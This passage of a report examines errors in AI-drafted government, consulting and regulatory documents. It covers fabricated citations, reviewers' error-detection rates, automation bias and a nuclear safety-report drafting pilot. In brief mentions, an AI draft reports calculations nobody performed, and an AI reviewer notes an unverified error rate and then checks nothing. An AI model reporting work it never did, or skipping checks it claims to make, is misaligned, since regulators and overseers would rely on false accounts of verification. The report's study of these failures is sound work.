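The public knows about the AI only because the firm mentioned it. Missing process validation looks the same whether or not a plant has used a language model, so without the firm's remark the letter would have been an ordinary one about a badly run factory.

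### Invented studies in US health documents

The US Department of Health and Human Services funds local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. In June 2026 it issued two notices with new conditions for grants. One condition required programmes to teach "body literacy", which the department described as an understanding of how a healthy body works. The notices cited seven articles on the subject.

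Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued in July. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up the seven articles and reported in a sworn declaration that she could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be entirely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals. On 19 August the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) described such citations as "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

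The real articles would have given the department's claims little support. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), one was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, but the department had cited it as a source on how adolescents make decisions about sex.

The false citations appeared where the department most needed evidence. By law, most of the programme's money must go to copying approaches that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. In its own notice, the department acknowledged that the country had almost no standards for body literacy education, and the record before the court contained no pregnancy prevention curriculum built around body literacy. If a model did supply the references, it put plausible text where evidence was needed, as AiVA did when its draft for Farley reported calculations that nobody had done.

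No one has proved that an AI model produced the errors in the notices. Judge Christopher Cooper inferred AI use from the pattern of errors but made no finding about who or what wrote the notices. The ruling is also preliminary, and the government had said little about the merits, arguing that the emergency schedule did not allow a full discussion. Press accounts have been somewhat firmer than the ruling. HealthDay, for example, attributes the count of invented articles to the judge, but he was quoting one side's lawyer.

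The judge gave the false citations in the footnotes only a few lines in a 61-page opinion. She or he also found several other faults, including vague conditions and a failure to acknowledge that the policy had changed, which would probably have been enough to decide the motion on their own. The court's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) stopped the department from implementing the policy until a final ruling, but the judge declined for the time being to restore grants the department had already cancelled. Filings listed by Georgetown Law show that the two sides were still arguing about the money in mid-September.

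The evidence of AI use is stronger for the White House's 2025 "MAHA Report" on the health of American children. The news outlet NOTUS first reported that the report cited some studies that did not exist. The Washington Post then checked the 522 footnotes in an early version and reported, in an article carried by the Daily Herald, that at least 37 appeared more than once and that others named the wrong author. Some of the web addresses contained the string "oaicite", a marker that OpenAI's tools leave.

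A careless person can garble a reference but is very unlikely to type that marker, so it is good evidence that somebody used an OpenAI tool to collect some of the references. It doesn't show that the tool wrote the report's text, or that every faulty footnote came from it. PolitiFact notes that the invented references had the right format, named reputable journals and included realistic digital identifiers, so a reviewer who only checked that each footnote looked complete would have passed them. The government later updated the report online.

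### Consultants' reports and other governments

Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a 237-page report for the Australian government that cited nonexistent academic papers and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. An outside researcher spotted the errors. In a revised version later published on a government website, the firm acknowledged using Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models, to help create the report (Fortune, 2025). Deloitte had to refund part of its fee.

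Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with another government report. In a statement that Firstpost reproduced, the firm said AI had not written the report and had only supported "a small number of research citations", which it did not identify.

Both firms said the corrections left their findings unchanged. That could be true, particularly if the writers reached their conclusions first and added the references later. But this defence is awkward because it implies that the findings depended little on the references. An applicant could hardly use it for a safety submission, where the source documents are the evidence. If Cameron's uncertainty report for Farley had not existed, the case for raising the plant's power would have failed.

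AI use was also confirmed in an earlier case in Alaska. The state's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used generative AI to draft a policy on mobile phones in schools, and the resulting state document cited studies that do not exist. The Alaska Beacon (2024) found that the document did not mention AI and that some of the false information had reached the state education board, which was supposed to consider the policy.

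In April 2026, South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy that cited fake research, 17 days after publishing it. According to Rest of World, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation" and promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. Because Malatsi was drawing an inference about his own government's document, his statement is stronger evidence than an outsider's suspicion, but weaker than an admission from whoever wrote the text.

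The evidence is weaker for a 2025 report by EY Canada. Raconteur reports that GPTZero, which sells AI-text detection software, counted 16 nonexistent sources among the report's 27 citations and said four more might not exist online. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases, but its count is still useful because others can check whether a source exists. AI is suspected of producing the false citations, but this has not been confirmed.

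Outsiders found most of these errors: an opposing lawyer, journalists, a researcher and a software vendor. The organisations' own reviewers may have caught others, but when a reviewer removes an invented study before publication, the error goes unreported. The public cases are therefore those in which internal review failed or did not happen.

### Nuclear licences and environmental reviews

There appears to be no public report of a confirmed AI error in a filed nuclear licence application. Most of the publicly known AI drafts in this field, such as the Gordian chapter, are trials. Critics argue largely from the general weaknesses of the technology. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, for instance, cites research on how often language models give inaccurate results and warns that even very small errors could compromise safety thresholds.

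US law requires federal agencies to take a "hard look" at the environmental effects of major actions, and agencies record the result in an environmental impact statement. Agencies have started pilot programmes to prepare these statements with AI, according to Saren's *Using AI in NEPA Review* (2025). *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that the Interior Department says AI has already streamlined its environmental reviews. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes a joint test with OpenAI of AI agents on this kind of drafting. Private developers also use AI to collate environmental assessments for planning applications, according to Duck's *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (2026).

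Even so, no confirmed AI error in an impact statement seems to have become public. This is slightly stronger evidence that errors are rare than the lack of reported errors in nuclear applications, because impact statements are public, they cite published research that anyone can look up, and opponents of a project can challenge them in court. Beveridge & Diamond warn that opponents may try to exploit an agency's use of AI in such challenges. If invented studies were common in impact statements, somebody would probably have found one by now. But agencies have not been using AI for long, and opponents may only just be starting to look.

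Aviation safety cases and applications for drugs and medical devices are much harder to judge from outside because much of their content is confidential.

### Why few public cases are weak evidence

Fortune (2026) reported a running tally of 1,459 legal decisions that dealt with inaccurate AI-generated material. Such cases rose from two or three a month a year earlier to around five a day by May 2026.

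AI errors may be reported more often in court filings because they are easier to discover there, not because lawyers are more careless than engineers or toxicologists. In a lawsuit, the other side has a strong incentive to look up each case that a brief cites, and can do it in minutes. If a case does not exist, the judge often says so in a public decision. A drug company submits its toxicology summary to a regulator in confidence, so no opponent can read it.

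For an AI error in a submission to become a known incident, someone has to notice it, someone has to trace it to AI, and someone has to make that public. A rough calculation shows how much can disappear along the way. Suppose that 100 filed submissions contain a serious error from an AI draft. Suppose also that a reviewer notices half of these errors, that one in ten of the noticed errors is traced to AI, and that one in ten of those becomes public. The expected number of public cases is

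100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5

If the submissions are independent, the chance of seeing no public case is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61 per cent. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that an absence of reports is compatible with 100 serious errors. It is also compatible with none, especially if applicants have so far filed very few AI-drafted submissions.

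Tracing an error to AI is probably the hardest of these steps, because organisations rarely disclose how they wrote a document. Alaska's policy did not mention AI, and Deloitte acknowledged using it for its Australian report only in the corrected version. When the NRC asks an applicant why two chapters give different values for thermal power, the applicant can correct the value without saying whether a person or AI made the error. The request and the answer are often public in nuclear licensing, but they may not show whether AI was used.

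Wrong numbers are harder to catch than fabricated citations, and harder to trace to a language model. Anyone with a library catalogue can check whether a cited paper exists, and people now associate nonexistent papers with language models. To find that Farley's containment has a design pressure of 54 psig and not 55, a reader needs the right plant document and a reason to open it. The reader would then most likely assume it was a typing error, since people made many of those before language models existed, as the registry entries from 2015 show. Even the references in a submission can be hard to check, because they are often internal report numbers that library catalogues don't list.

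Almost all the public cases involve invented citations because those are the errors outsiders can find, so the cases are a poor guide to which errors are most common. A search for nonexistent papers would have caught none of the published examples of errors in the Takeda drafts. An applicant who responds to the Deloitte case by checking every reference may still miss more serious errors.

A study in The Lancet, described by Raconteur, found fabricated references in 56.9 of every 10,000 biomedical papers by early 2026, twelve times the rate in 2023. Fortune reports that most of the affected papers had only one or two among several dozen real references, so a spot check can easily miss them. If one reference in 40 is false, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. Researchers can instead use software to check every reference in thousands of papers against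 a public database. They cannot check the doses in confidential toxicology summaries this way, because the study reports with the correct values are also confidential.

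## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

Applicants rely on people to find the errors in an AI draft before filing it. How well this works depends on the detection rate, which is the share of errors a reviewer finds. Nobody appears to have published a detection rate for engineers reviewing an AI-drafted safety analysis report, or for toxicologists reviewing an AI-drafted summary. In the closest experiments, doctors checked notes, messages and scan reports. In the experiments that counted errors, readers missed on average about 40 to 75 per cent of the errors.

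### Why reviewing differs from writing

Someone writing a toxicology summary has to open the study reports to find each dose and decide what the summary should cover, but a reviewer of an AI draft can approve the finished sentences without opening any of the reports. The style also gives the reviewer little warning of errors, because a language model writes wrong values as smoothly as right ones, while human writers often become vague when they don't understand something.

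Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the problem. It was first described in aviation. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The drop was smaller for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

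Someone reviewing a good AI draft is in a similar position, because they may read dozens of correct statements before each wrong one. The comparison is imperfect, because rating a mammogram is a judgement, whereas a reviewer can look up the design pressure of Farley's containment, though that only helps if they doubt the figure in the draft.

The same thing happens with written work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5 per cent of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those given GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60 per cent of the time. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that the time saved was worth the lost accuracy only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes. Few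 errors in a filed submission can be fixed that quickly.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and time pressure as conditions that make automation bias more likely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to a machine more when its output is hard to verify. A toxicology summary due soon after the last results arrive meets all of these conditions. Fatigue probably also matters when people review a 208-page chapter, but the experiments used short texts and did not measure it. People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, so reviewers may miss a larger share of the errors in a draft that has few.

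Omissions are hard to catch because the draft contains nothing for the reviewer to doubt. Reviewers also easily end up using the draft's headings as their checklist, which is a form of anchoring, the influence of a first version on later judgements. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work that the tool was supposed to do. This is too strong for regulatory submissions, because rules and guidance list much of the required content and a reviewer can compare the draft with the list. The claim is closer to the truth when the draft omits an unexpected finding from one of 61 study reports, because no list would mention that finding.

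### How many planted errors people find

Researchers can measure detection most cleanly by planting errors, because they then know how many there are. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected the published results in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, as background to their own tests of automated checks on clinical notes. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and a similar share of the omissions. Omissions were therefore no harder to find than false statements, contrary to what the argument about missing content would predict.

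Reviewers catch more errors with the source in front of them. Bedi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, studied clinicians reviewing summaries of medical documents. Fox and colleagues report that clinicians who had the source document found 50.4 per cent of the omissions, and treat this figure as an optimistic upper limit.

The highest average comes from the easier task of finding missing words, which a reader can often notice from the sentence alone. In Shen and colleagues' study, twelve radiologists found 61.8 per cent of the missing words on average, but individual rates ranged from 42 to 92 per cent. An applicant that has never measured its own reviewers' detection rates has little idea where in that range they fall.

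In MEDEC, a test built on clinical notes, two physicians correctly judged whether a note contained an error 81 and 69 per cent of the time. These figures measure overall accuracy rather than the share of errors caught, because they include correct answers about notes without errors. If most notes were clean, a reader who never reported an error would also score well.

These numbers all depend on what counts as an error, and professionals disagree about that. In one study that Fox and colleagues describe, ten clinicians agreed only fairly well on whether an automated reviewer's warnings were genuine. In another, clinicians found errors in 6.2 per cent of a set of AI-generated notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4 per cent of them. The gap may include both errors the clinicians missed and false alarms.

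### Doctors who edit AI drafts

Some hospitals now give clinicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real-world pilots, clinicians almost always had to edit the drafts before sending them. Many clinicians felt that the drafts lightened their work, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Applicants should therefore be cautious about reviewers' own estimates of how much time a drafting tool saves.

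The drafts can also create work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that drafts often missed clinical context. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York used only 19.4 per cent of their AI drafts. The AI also drafted replies to the many messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read.

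Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* describes an earlier study in which 7 per cent of AI drafts would have been unsafe to send unedited. If physicians caught a third of those, the top of the range in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, nearly 5 in every 100 drafts would still be unsafe when sent. This figure is only an illustration, because it combines two separate studies and a dangerous reply may be easier to spot than an average error.

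A randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital had more favourable results. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) had 17 physicians write discharge summaries and referrals for six fictional eye patients. Eight edited AI drafts, and nine wrote from scratch with matching templates. Editing was about 59 seconds faster for a summary and about 53 seconds slower for a referral, so the differences nearly cancel out for a patient who needs both. Neither difference was statistically significant.

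Eye specialists who did not know which method had produced a document then rated its overall quality from 0 to 10.

| Document | AI draft, unedited | Physician alone | AI draft edited by a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The physicians clearly improved the drafts. Their edited documents were also better than those of colleagues who wrote alone, although in the main analysis this difference was statistically significant only for referrals. This is good evidence that human editing is worth doing, but it doesn't show what share of errors the physicians caught, because the researchers planted no errors and a document with an overall score of 8 could still contain a wrong dose. Only one specialist rated each document, and the hospital's eye department had helped to develop the tool. The tool also had a fairly easy task, which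 was mostly to extract facts from one patient's record and put them into a template.

Results conflict across the wider literature. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies and judged none to have a low risk of bias. In one study, AI assistance cut the time to read a brain scan from 61 to 53 seconds. In another, radiologists took 18.3 seconds to edit a report conclusion drafted by a model, compared with a radiologist baseline of 12.2 seconds, and changed about twice as many words. Huang, Zhu and Ni could not combine the studies into an overall estimate and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

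The review also includes a large chest X-ray study, one of the few to compare AI and human reports directly. Readers found 70.5 per cent of the AI reports and 73.3 per cent of the radiologists' reports acceptable. They marked missed findings in 18.5 per cent of ratings for the AI reports and 17.8 per cent for the radiologists', and invented or mistaken findings in 11.3 and 9.7 per cent respectively. The AI reports were slightly worse on each measure, but the number of faults readers found in the human reports may be more important.

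### How far do clinical notes resemble submissions?

Clinical notes and regulatory summaries both condense a longer record and contain values that can harm someone if they are wrong, and a named professional takes responsibility for each. Automation bias should therefore affect reviewers of both. However, a submission's reviewers have advantages that should help them find wrong values. Doctors in these studies spent seconds or minutes on a document, while an applicant's reviewers may spend weeks, and specialists in several fields may read the same draft. A submission's sources are also usually finished reports with page numbers, whereas a clinical note often records a conversation.

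They may not help with omissions. The Kyoto physicians worked from one patient's record, while the larger Takeda application was based on about 18,870 pages, and no reviewer can keep that much material in mind and notice what is missing.

Repetition may make omissions even harder to see. In the notes that Fox and colleagues examined, 32 per cent of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the main statement of a fact was missing but another clear mention remained, none of their practical automated checks could reliably detect the omission, and they found no published figure for how often people do. Submissions also repeat important values and findings across many chapters. For example, if a toxicology summary lost its account of liver damage in dogs but the conclusions still mentioned the liver, a reader might well think the summary had covered the subject.

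The hospital results show that trained professionals miss many errors, but they don't show what share nuclear or drug reviewers miss. Those reviewers probably catch a higher share of wrong values than the hospital professionals did, and could catch a higher or lower share of omissions.

### How many errors remain

The number of wrong statements left after two reviews is

errors left = statements × error rate × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂)

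where d₁ is the first reviewer's detection rate and d₂ is the share that the second reviewer finds of the errors the first one missed.

A hypothetical submission with 10,000 statements, 1 per cent of them wrong, contains 100 errors. A reviewer who finds 80 per cent of them leaves 20, and a second reviewer who finds 80 per cent of those leaves 4. If the second reviewer tends to miss some of the same kinds of error as the first and finds only 40 per cent of the remaining 20, 12 are left, three times as many.

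The error rate in this example is plausible for clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites Asgari and colleagues' study of 12,999 sentences, which found a hallucination rate of 1.47 per cent and an omission rate of 3.45 per cent. The 80 per cent detection rate is higher than the averages from the planted-error experiments. The table shows the results for the same 100 errors at lower detection rates.

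| First reviewer finds | Second reviewer finds, of what is left | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 4 |
| 80% | 40% | 12 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 30% | 30% | 49 |

Reviewers share a blind spot whenever some errors are harder to find than others, even if they are careful and don't talk to each other. Suppose that about 67 of the 100 errors are obvious and every reviewer finds them, and that each reviewer has a 40 per cent chance of finding any one of the rest. Each reviewer working alone then finds 80 errors on average, about 67 obvious ones and 13 hard ones. The 20 that the first reviewer misses are all hard, so the second reviewer finds only 8 of them and 12 remain. If all the errors were equally hard to find, two independent reviewers with the same 80 per cent detection rate would leave only 4.

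Independent verification, in which a competent person who did not do the work checks it, can have the same problem. A second toxicologist with the same training may catch and miss the same errors as the first. A statistician may catch fewer errors overall but more of those the first toxicologist missed.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested how many AI reviewers caught. The best single system caught 71, and the others caught 22 of the 29 it missed. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, which suggests that AI reviewers have a blind spot for missing information. Human reviewers may have different blind spots, but the same reasoning supports using reviewers who differ from each other.

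The formula covers only statements that appear in the draft, so an applicant has to count omissions separately, as a share of the content that should be there. It also gives a misspelling the same weight as a doubled dose, and it does not account for new errors that reviewers introduce when they make corrections.

### What could raise the detection rate?

The most direct remedy is to check each statement against its source instead of reading the draft through. Evidence that this works comes mainly from AI reviewers. Lijo had a language model check short financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. Across three versions of the test, the reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews where it had not looked up such a line. Human reviewers also make mistakes when they do look, but requiring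 them to open the source at least removes the easier way to miss an error, which is not looking.

The same experiment tested the effect of misplaced confidence. When 30 per cent of the drafts contained an error and Lijo told the reviewer so, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo gave the error rate as 3 per cent, 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. An instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. People may respond better to a warning, but an applicant should not rely on one to make its staff check more carefully. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations from the AI do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

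The most promising way to catch omissions is to list what the document should contain before reading it. Fox and colleagues found that AI checkers did poorly when asked whether anything was missing from a clinical note. The best of the ordinary designs flagged 8.3 per cent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of the complete ones. Two other versions first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each of them in the note. One flagged 24.6 per cent of the notes with an omission and 2.7 per cent of the complete ones, and the other flagged 36.9 per cent and 6.2 per cent. Both still missed most of the notes with an omission.

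A checklist does the same job for a human reviewer, who then has to answer "Is the dose-formulation analysis here?" instead of "Is anything missing?" With one, reviewers would probably have caught the analysis missing from every relevant Takeda draft. A checklist doesn't help them notice a missing topic that its author didn't know about, and it works poorly if they tick the boxes from memory. No published experiment seems to have measured how much checklists help people who review AI-drafted submissions.

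Reviewers can also form a judgement before they see the draft. A toxicologist might read the key study reports, write down the main findings, the no observed adverse effect level and the reasons for it, and only then compare these notes with the AI's summary. This could help, since the consultants who worked without GPT-4 were right far more often than those who had its answer. But nobody in that experiment formed a view before consulting the AI, so it supports the method only indirectly. The method also takes time, which probably limits it to the few conclusions that matter most.

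Seeding a draft with errors lets a manager estimate how many real errors a reviewer missed. The manager plants known errors, records them, and counts how many the reviewer finds. Suppose, in another invented case, that the reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors and 60 real ones. The estimated detection rate is 75 per cent, so the draft probably contained about 60 / 0.75 = 80 real errors, of which about 20 remain. But with only 20 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 51 to 91 per cent, so the number of remaining errors could be anywhere from about 6 to 58.

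The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Lijo warns that planted errors can overstate detection, which would make the estimated number of remaining errors too low. Seeding may also keep reviewers alert, especially if they meet a planted error early, before a run of correct statements has built up their trust. This benefit is plausible but unproven for this kind of work. Seeding also carries the risk that someone forgets to remove a planted error before filing.

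Automated warnings may also help reviewers. In a small randomised study with three clinicians, Bedi and colleagues tested software that marks possible omissions in a summary. The software alone marked 56.7 per cent of the true omissions, and the clinicians independently highlighted 52.2 per cent of the passages it marked. But when clinicians had the software, the researchers counted an omission as found if the software had marked it, even if the clinician ignored the mark. The study therefore cannot show how much the warnings improved the clinicians' own work.

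### What checking does to the time saved

Careful review uses up part of the time that AI drafting saves. AutoIND took 3.7 hours on the first Takeda application, compared with an estimated 100 hours by hand, a saving of 96 per cent. To use invented figures, suppose the summaries contain 3,000 statements that need checking and a reviewer takes one minute to trace each to its source. Checking then takes 50 hours, which brings the total with AI to 53.7 hours and reduces the saving to 46 per cent. At two minutes per statement, the total is 103.7 hours and no time is saved.

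That comparison understates the AI's saving if a human draft would get the same checks. With 50 hours of checking for each draft, the human draft takes 150 hours in total and the AI draft 53.7, a saving of 64 per cent. With 100 hours of checking each, the saving is 48 per cent. The right figure probably lies between counting the checks only for the AI draft and counting them equally for both, because a person who looks up each value while writing has already done some of the checking. Correcting errors and dealing with padding take more time. A reviewer should cut the padding before tracing the draft's statements.

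Lijo finds a similar limit in GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to test its models. Experts took 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Even if the AI produced perfect work instantly, an expert who reviewed every result could finish at most 3.7 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement that models could complete the tasks about 100 times faster than experts leaves out the time spent on review. Lijo estimates that an expert using GPT-5 would finish 1.12 times as fast if they had to redo each unsatisfactory result from scratch.

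Some professionals already find it burdensome to check what models write. Hu, Yao and Lu (2025), in *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, interviewed 24 people in fields such as law, healthcare and finance, some of whom treated everything a model wrote as an unverified draft. One analyst said, "it's just adding to my 'auditing' workload". The interviews took place in 2024, and better models may since have reduced the number of corrections, but reviewers still have to check just as many statements.

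The temptation is to check less as the models improve. Lijo describes checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/k)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If k is 5 minutes, a reviewer needs about 8 minutes to reach an 80 per cent chance and 16 minutes to reach 96 per cent. The second 8 minutes find only a fifth as many errors as the first 8.

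Lijo then calculates how long a reviewer should check each draft, assuming that a missed error takes 10 hours to fix later and one caught in time takes 10 minutes. The best checking time is about 12 minutes per draft if 10 per cent of drafts contain an error, and about 9 minutes if the model improves and only 5 per cent do. In both cases 0.85 per cent of the drafts still go out with an error, so the better model saves time but does not make the finished work more accurate. It makes sense to stop checking only when the model's own error rate falls below 0.85 per cent, and accuracy then improves with the model.

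The theory covers short documents with at most one important error each, and Lijo has tested parts of it only on an AI reviewer. It still helps in thinking about safety documents, where an error can lead to the loss of far more than 10 hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model's error rate is below the 0.85 per cent threshold, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. If an error led to the loss of 1,000 hours instead of 10, the threshold would be about a hundred times lower, and the test would take roughly 36,000 drafts without an error. No applicant files that many documents of one kind, so a good record with an AI tool will not justify skipping the review of a safety-critical section.

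Faster checking is a more realistic goal. In the invented Takeda example, linking each statement to the exact page of its source might cut the time per check from two minutes to 30 seconds. Checking all 3,000 statements would then take 25 hours instead of 100.

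## Which drafting methods and automated checks expose errors?

A drafting tool can link each sentence to its source page, and software can do some of the work of comparing the two. The most detailed published design of this kind for nuclear licensing is the system that Mandelli and colleagues built at Idaho National Laboratory to draft a safety analysis report for the AGN-201M, Idaho State University's small research reactor. They aim to tie every sentence to a source, or mark it as unresolved, before anyone files the report. They don't claim that the system prevents errors.

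### How the AGN-201M system drafts a section

The system draws on about 140 documents. It labels the reactor's current safety report, licence conditions and technical specifications as active, older versions as superseded, and general NRC guidance as reference material. Searches favour the active documents and use superseded ones only when the active ones contain too little evidence.

Software splits each document at its headings, so that a paragraph on coolant flow stays whole. It stores tables and figure captions as separate passages. Each passage has a source record with the document's name, the page, the section title and the time the software read it. The record also includes a hash, a short code that is computed from the content and changes if anyone alters the content. A separate database links passages that cite the same standard, describe the same component or report the same parameter,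 so the system can add related passages that a search would miss.

The system's searches by meaning and by keyword score passages on scales that nobody can compare directly, so it ignores the scores and combines the rankings:

score(c) = Σ wᵥ / (60 + rᵥ(c) + 1)

Here c is a passage, v is a search method and rᵥ(c) is the passage's position in that method's results. The weight wᵥ is 1.0 for the search by meaning and 1.5 for the keyword search. If positions start at zero, as the "+ 1" suggests, a passage that comes first by keyword and tenth by meaning scores 1.5/61 + 1/70 = 0.0389. With the positions swapped, it scores 0.0378. The 60 keeps one high ranking from deciding the result by itself. A passage that comes thirtieth in both searches scores 0.0278, while one that comes first by keyword but is missing from the results by meaning scores 0.0246.

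Before the model writes, software measures how closely the passages match each topic that the NRC's format guide requires. A system description counts as covered at a similarity of at least 0.40, a parameter value at 0.35, a design basis at 0.30 and an analysis result at 0.20. Scores up to 0.10 below these thresholds are near misses. If no passage reaches the near-miss range, the system flags the topic as having no evidence, and the analyst can add documents or change the search.

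The lowest threshold applies to analysis results, where an unsupported statement can be most serious. The Farley draft, for example, reported load calculations that nobody had done. A passage that only mentions such calculations could easily reach 0.20, so a topic may count as covered even when the analysis is missing.

The model then writes from the selected passages, following a template that lists the section's required topics and names any systems the reactor doesn't have. It must cite a passage for every factual claim. If the passages don't cover a required topic, it must insert a gap marker with "information not available" and the topic's name. The system keeps the cited text as the record and makes a clean copy for reading.

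Software compares each sentence with all the passages the model received and flags any sentence whose best match scores below 0.30. The team can then ask another copy of the language model to judge whether the passages contradict the flagged sentences or fail to support them. Once all the sections are drafted, a scan collects every physical value with a unit and lists parameters whose values differ between sections.

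### What the pilot found

| Pilot result | Count |
|---|---|
| Sections in the report | 53 |
| Sections the model drafted | 47 |
| Drafted sections with gap markers | 28 |
| Gap markers | 201 |
| Critical factual errors | 4 |
| Unsupported claims about systems the reactor lacks | 6 |
| Parameter conflicts | 3 |
| Sections redrafted | 9 |

The model drafted its 47 sections in about 90 minutes. The other six sections covered systems that the AGN-201M doesn't have, such as emergency core cooling, and needed only a statement that they did not apply. The six unsupported claims arose where nobody had yet specified in the drafting system's input that the equipment was absent.

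The gap markers are probably the pilot's most useful product. The affected sections had about seven each, and every marker names a topic that someone can research. Mandelli and colleagues attribute the gaps to incomplete source documents. They argue, plausibly, that a human author might hide such gaps with fluent prose.

However, the count of 201 doesn't show how many gaps the system missed. The model inserts the markers itself, so if it fills a gap with plausible text, no marker appears. A marker can also be a false alarm when the search misses existing evidence, as happened with the abbreviation MSLB at Farley. The pilot doesn't report what share of the real gaps received a marker or what share of the markers were real gaps, and an applicant would need to know both.

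Some drafts mark information as missing because the software could not read the file that contains it. *RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about regulations and company policies for the drug company Roche. Software initially failed to extract text from 140 of 454 PDF files. After optical character recognition, which turns images of text into text, only five still failed. A drafting tool that skipped this step could miss information in scanned reports, so an applicant should list unreadable files before trusting any gap markers.

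The clearest error in the pilot was a section that described the AGN-201M reactor's fuel as highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 per cent of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235. The reactor uses low-enriched uranium. The search had returned general NRC guidance for other types of reactor, and the template didn't direct it to documents about this one. For the same reason, another section omitted that the fuel is uranium dioxide in polyethylene, a plastic. The paper reports four critical errors but describes only these two.

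Requiring a citation wouldn't expose this error, and it wouldn't have exposed the 55 psig figure at Farley either. The team fixed the problem by adding low-enriched fuel to the section's search instructions. This fix works when somebody already knows the right answer, but it won't reveal an error that nobody suspects.

The team resolved the three parameter conflicts within one working day. The reactor's rated power differed between two chapters because one source gave a limit from before a licence amendment. Core excess reactivity, a measure of how much more reactive the core can be than a sustained chain reaction requires, also had inconsistent values. The two values for a coolant flow rate were measured under different conditions, so both may have been right.

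Other faults were mechanical. The model repeated text in three sections, in one case for more than 180,000 characters, so the team capped the output length. The model also failed to finish the section on the reactor control system because the evidence took up nearly all the text it could process at once. The team cut the evidence from 16 passages to 4, which let the model finish but could cause omissions.

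Sinha Roy and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the Microsoft tool. When the tool could use only one passage from each document, the section read like a standard template with few specific values. With eight passages, it described individual cooling subsystems but left a placeholder for the facility's name unfilled. When they set the required match to 100 per cent, the draft omitted the wind and snow loads included at 80 per cent. A stricter search can therefore reduce invented material but increase omissions.

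After redrafting nine sections, Mandelli and colleagues reported that no unsupported claims remained. They had developed the system they were assessing, and they report no review by an outside expert or the NRC. They also planted no errors, so the result gives no detection rate and shows only that they found no unsupported claims. A stronger test would use a different reactor, because the team adjusted the templates after seeing what went wrong on this one.

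### Why a similarity score can pass a false sentence

The 0.30 check uses the same kind of vectors as the search by meaning, so it measures how close two passages are in topic and wording. "The reactor uses highly enriched uranium" and "The reactor uses low-enriched uranium" contradict each other, but their similarity should be far above 0.30 because they have the same subject and nearly the same words. Mandelli and colleagues report that a review after the run found the fuel error, but they don't say whether the similarity check flagged it.

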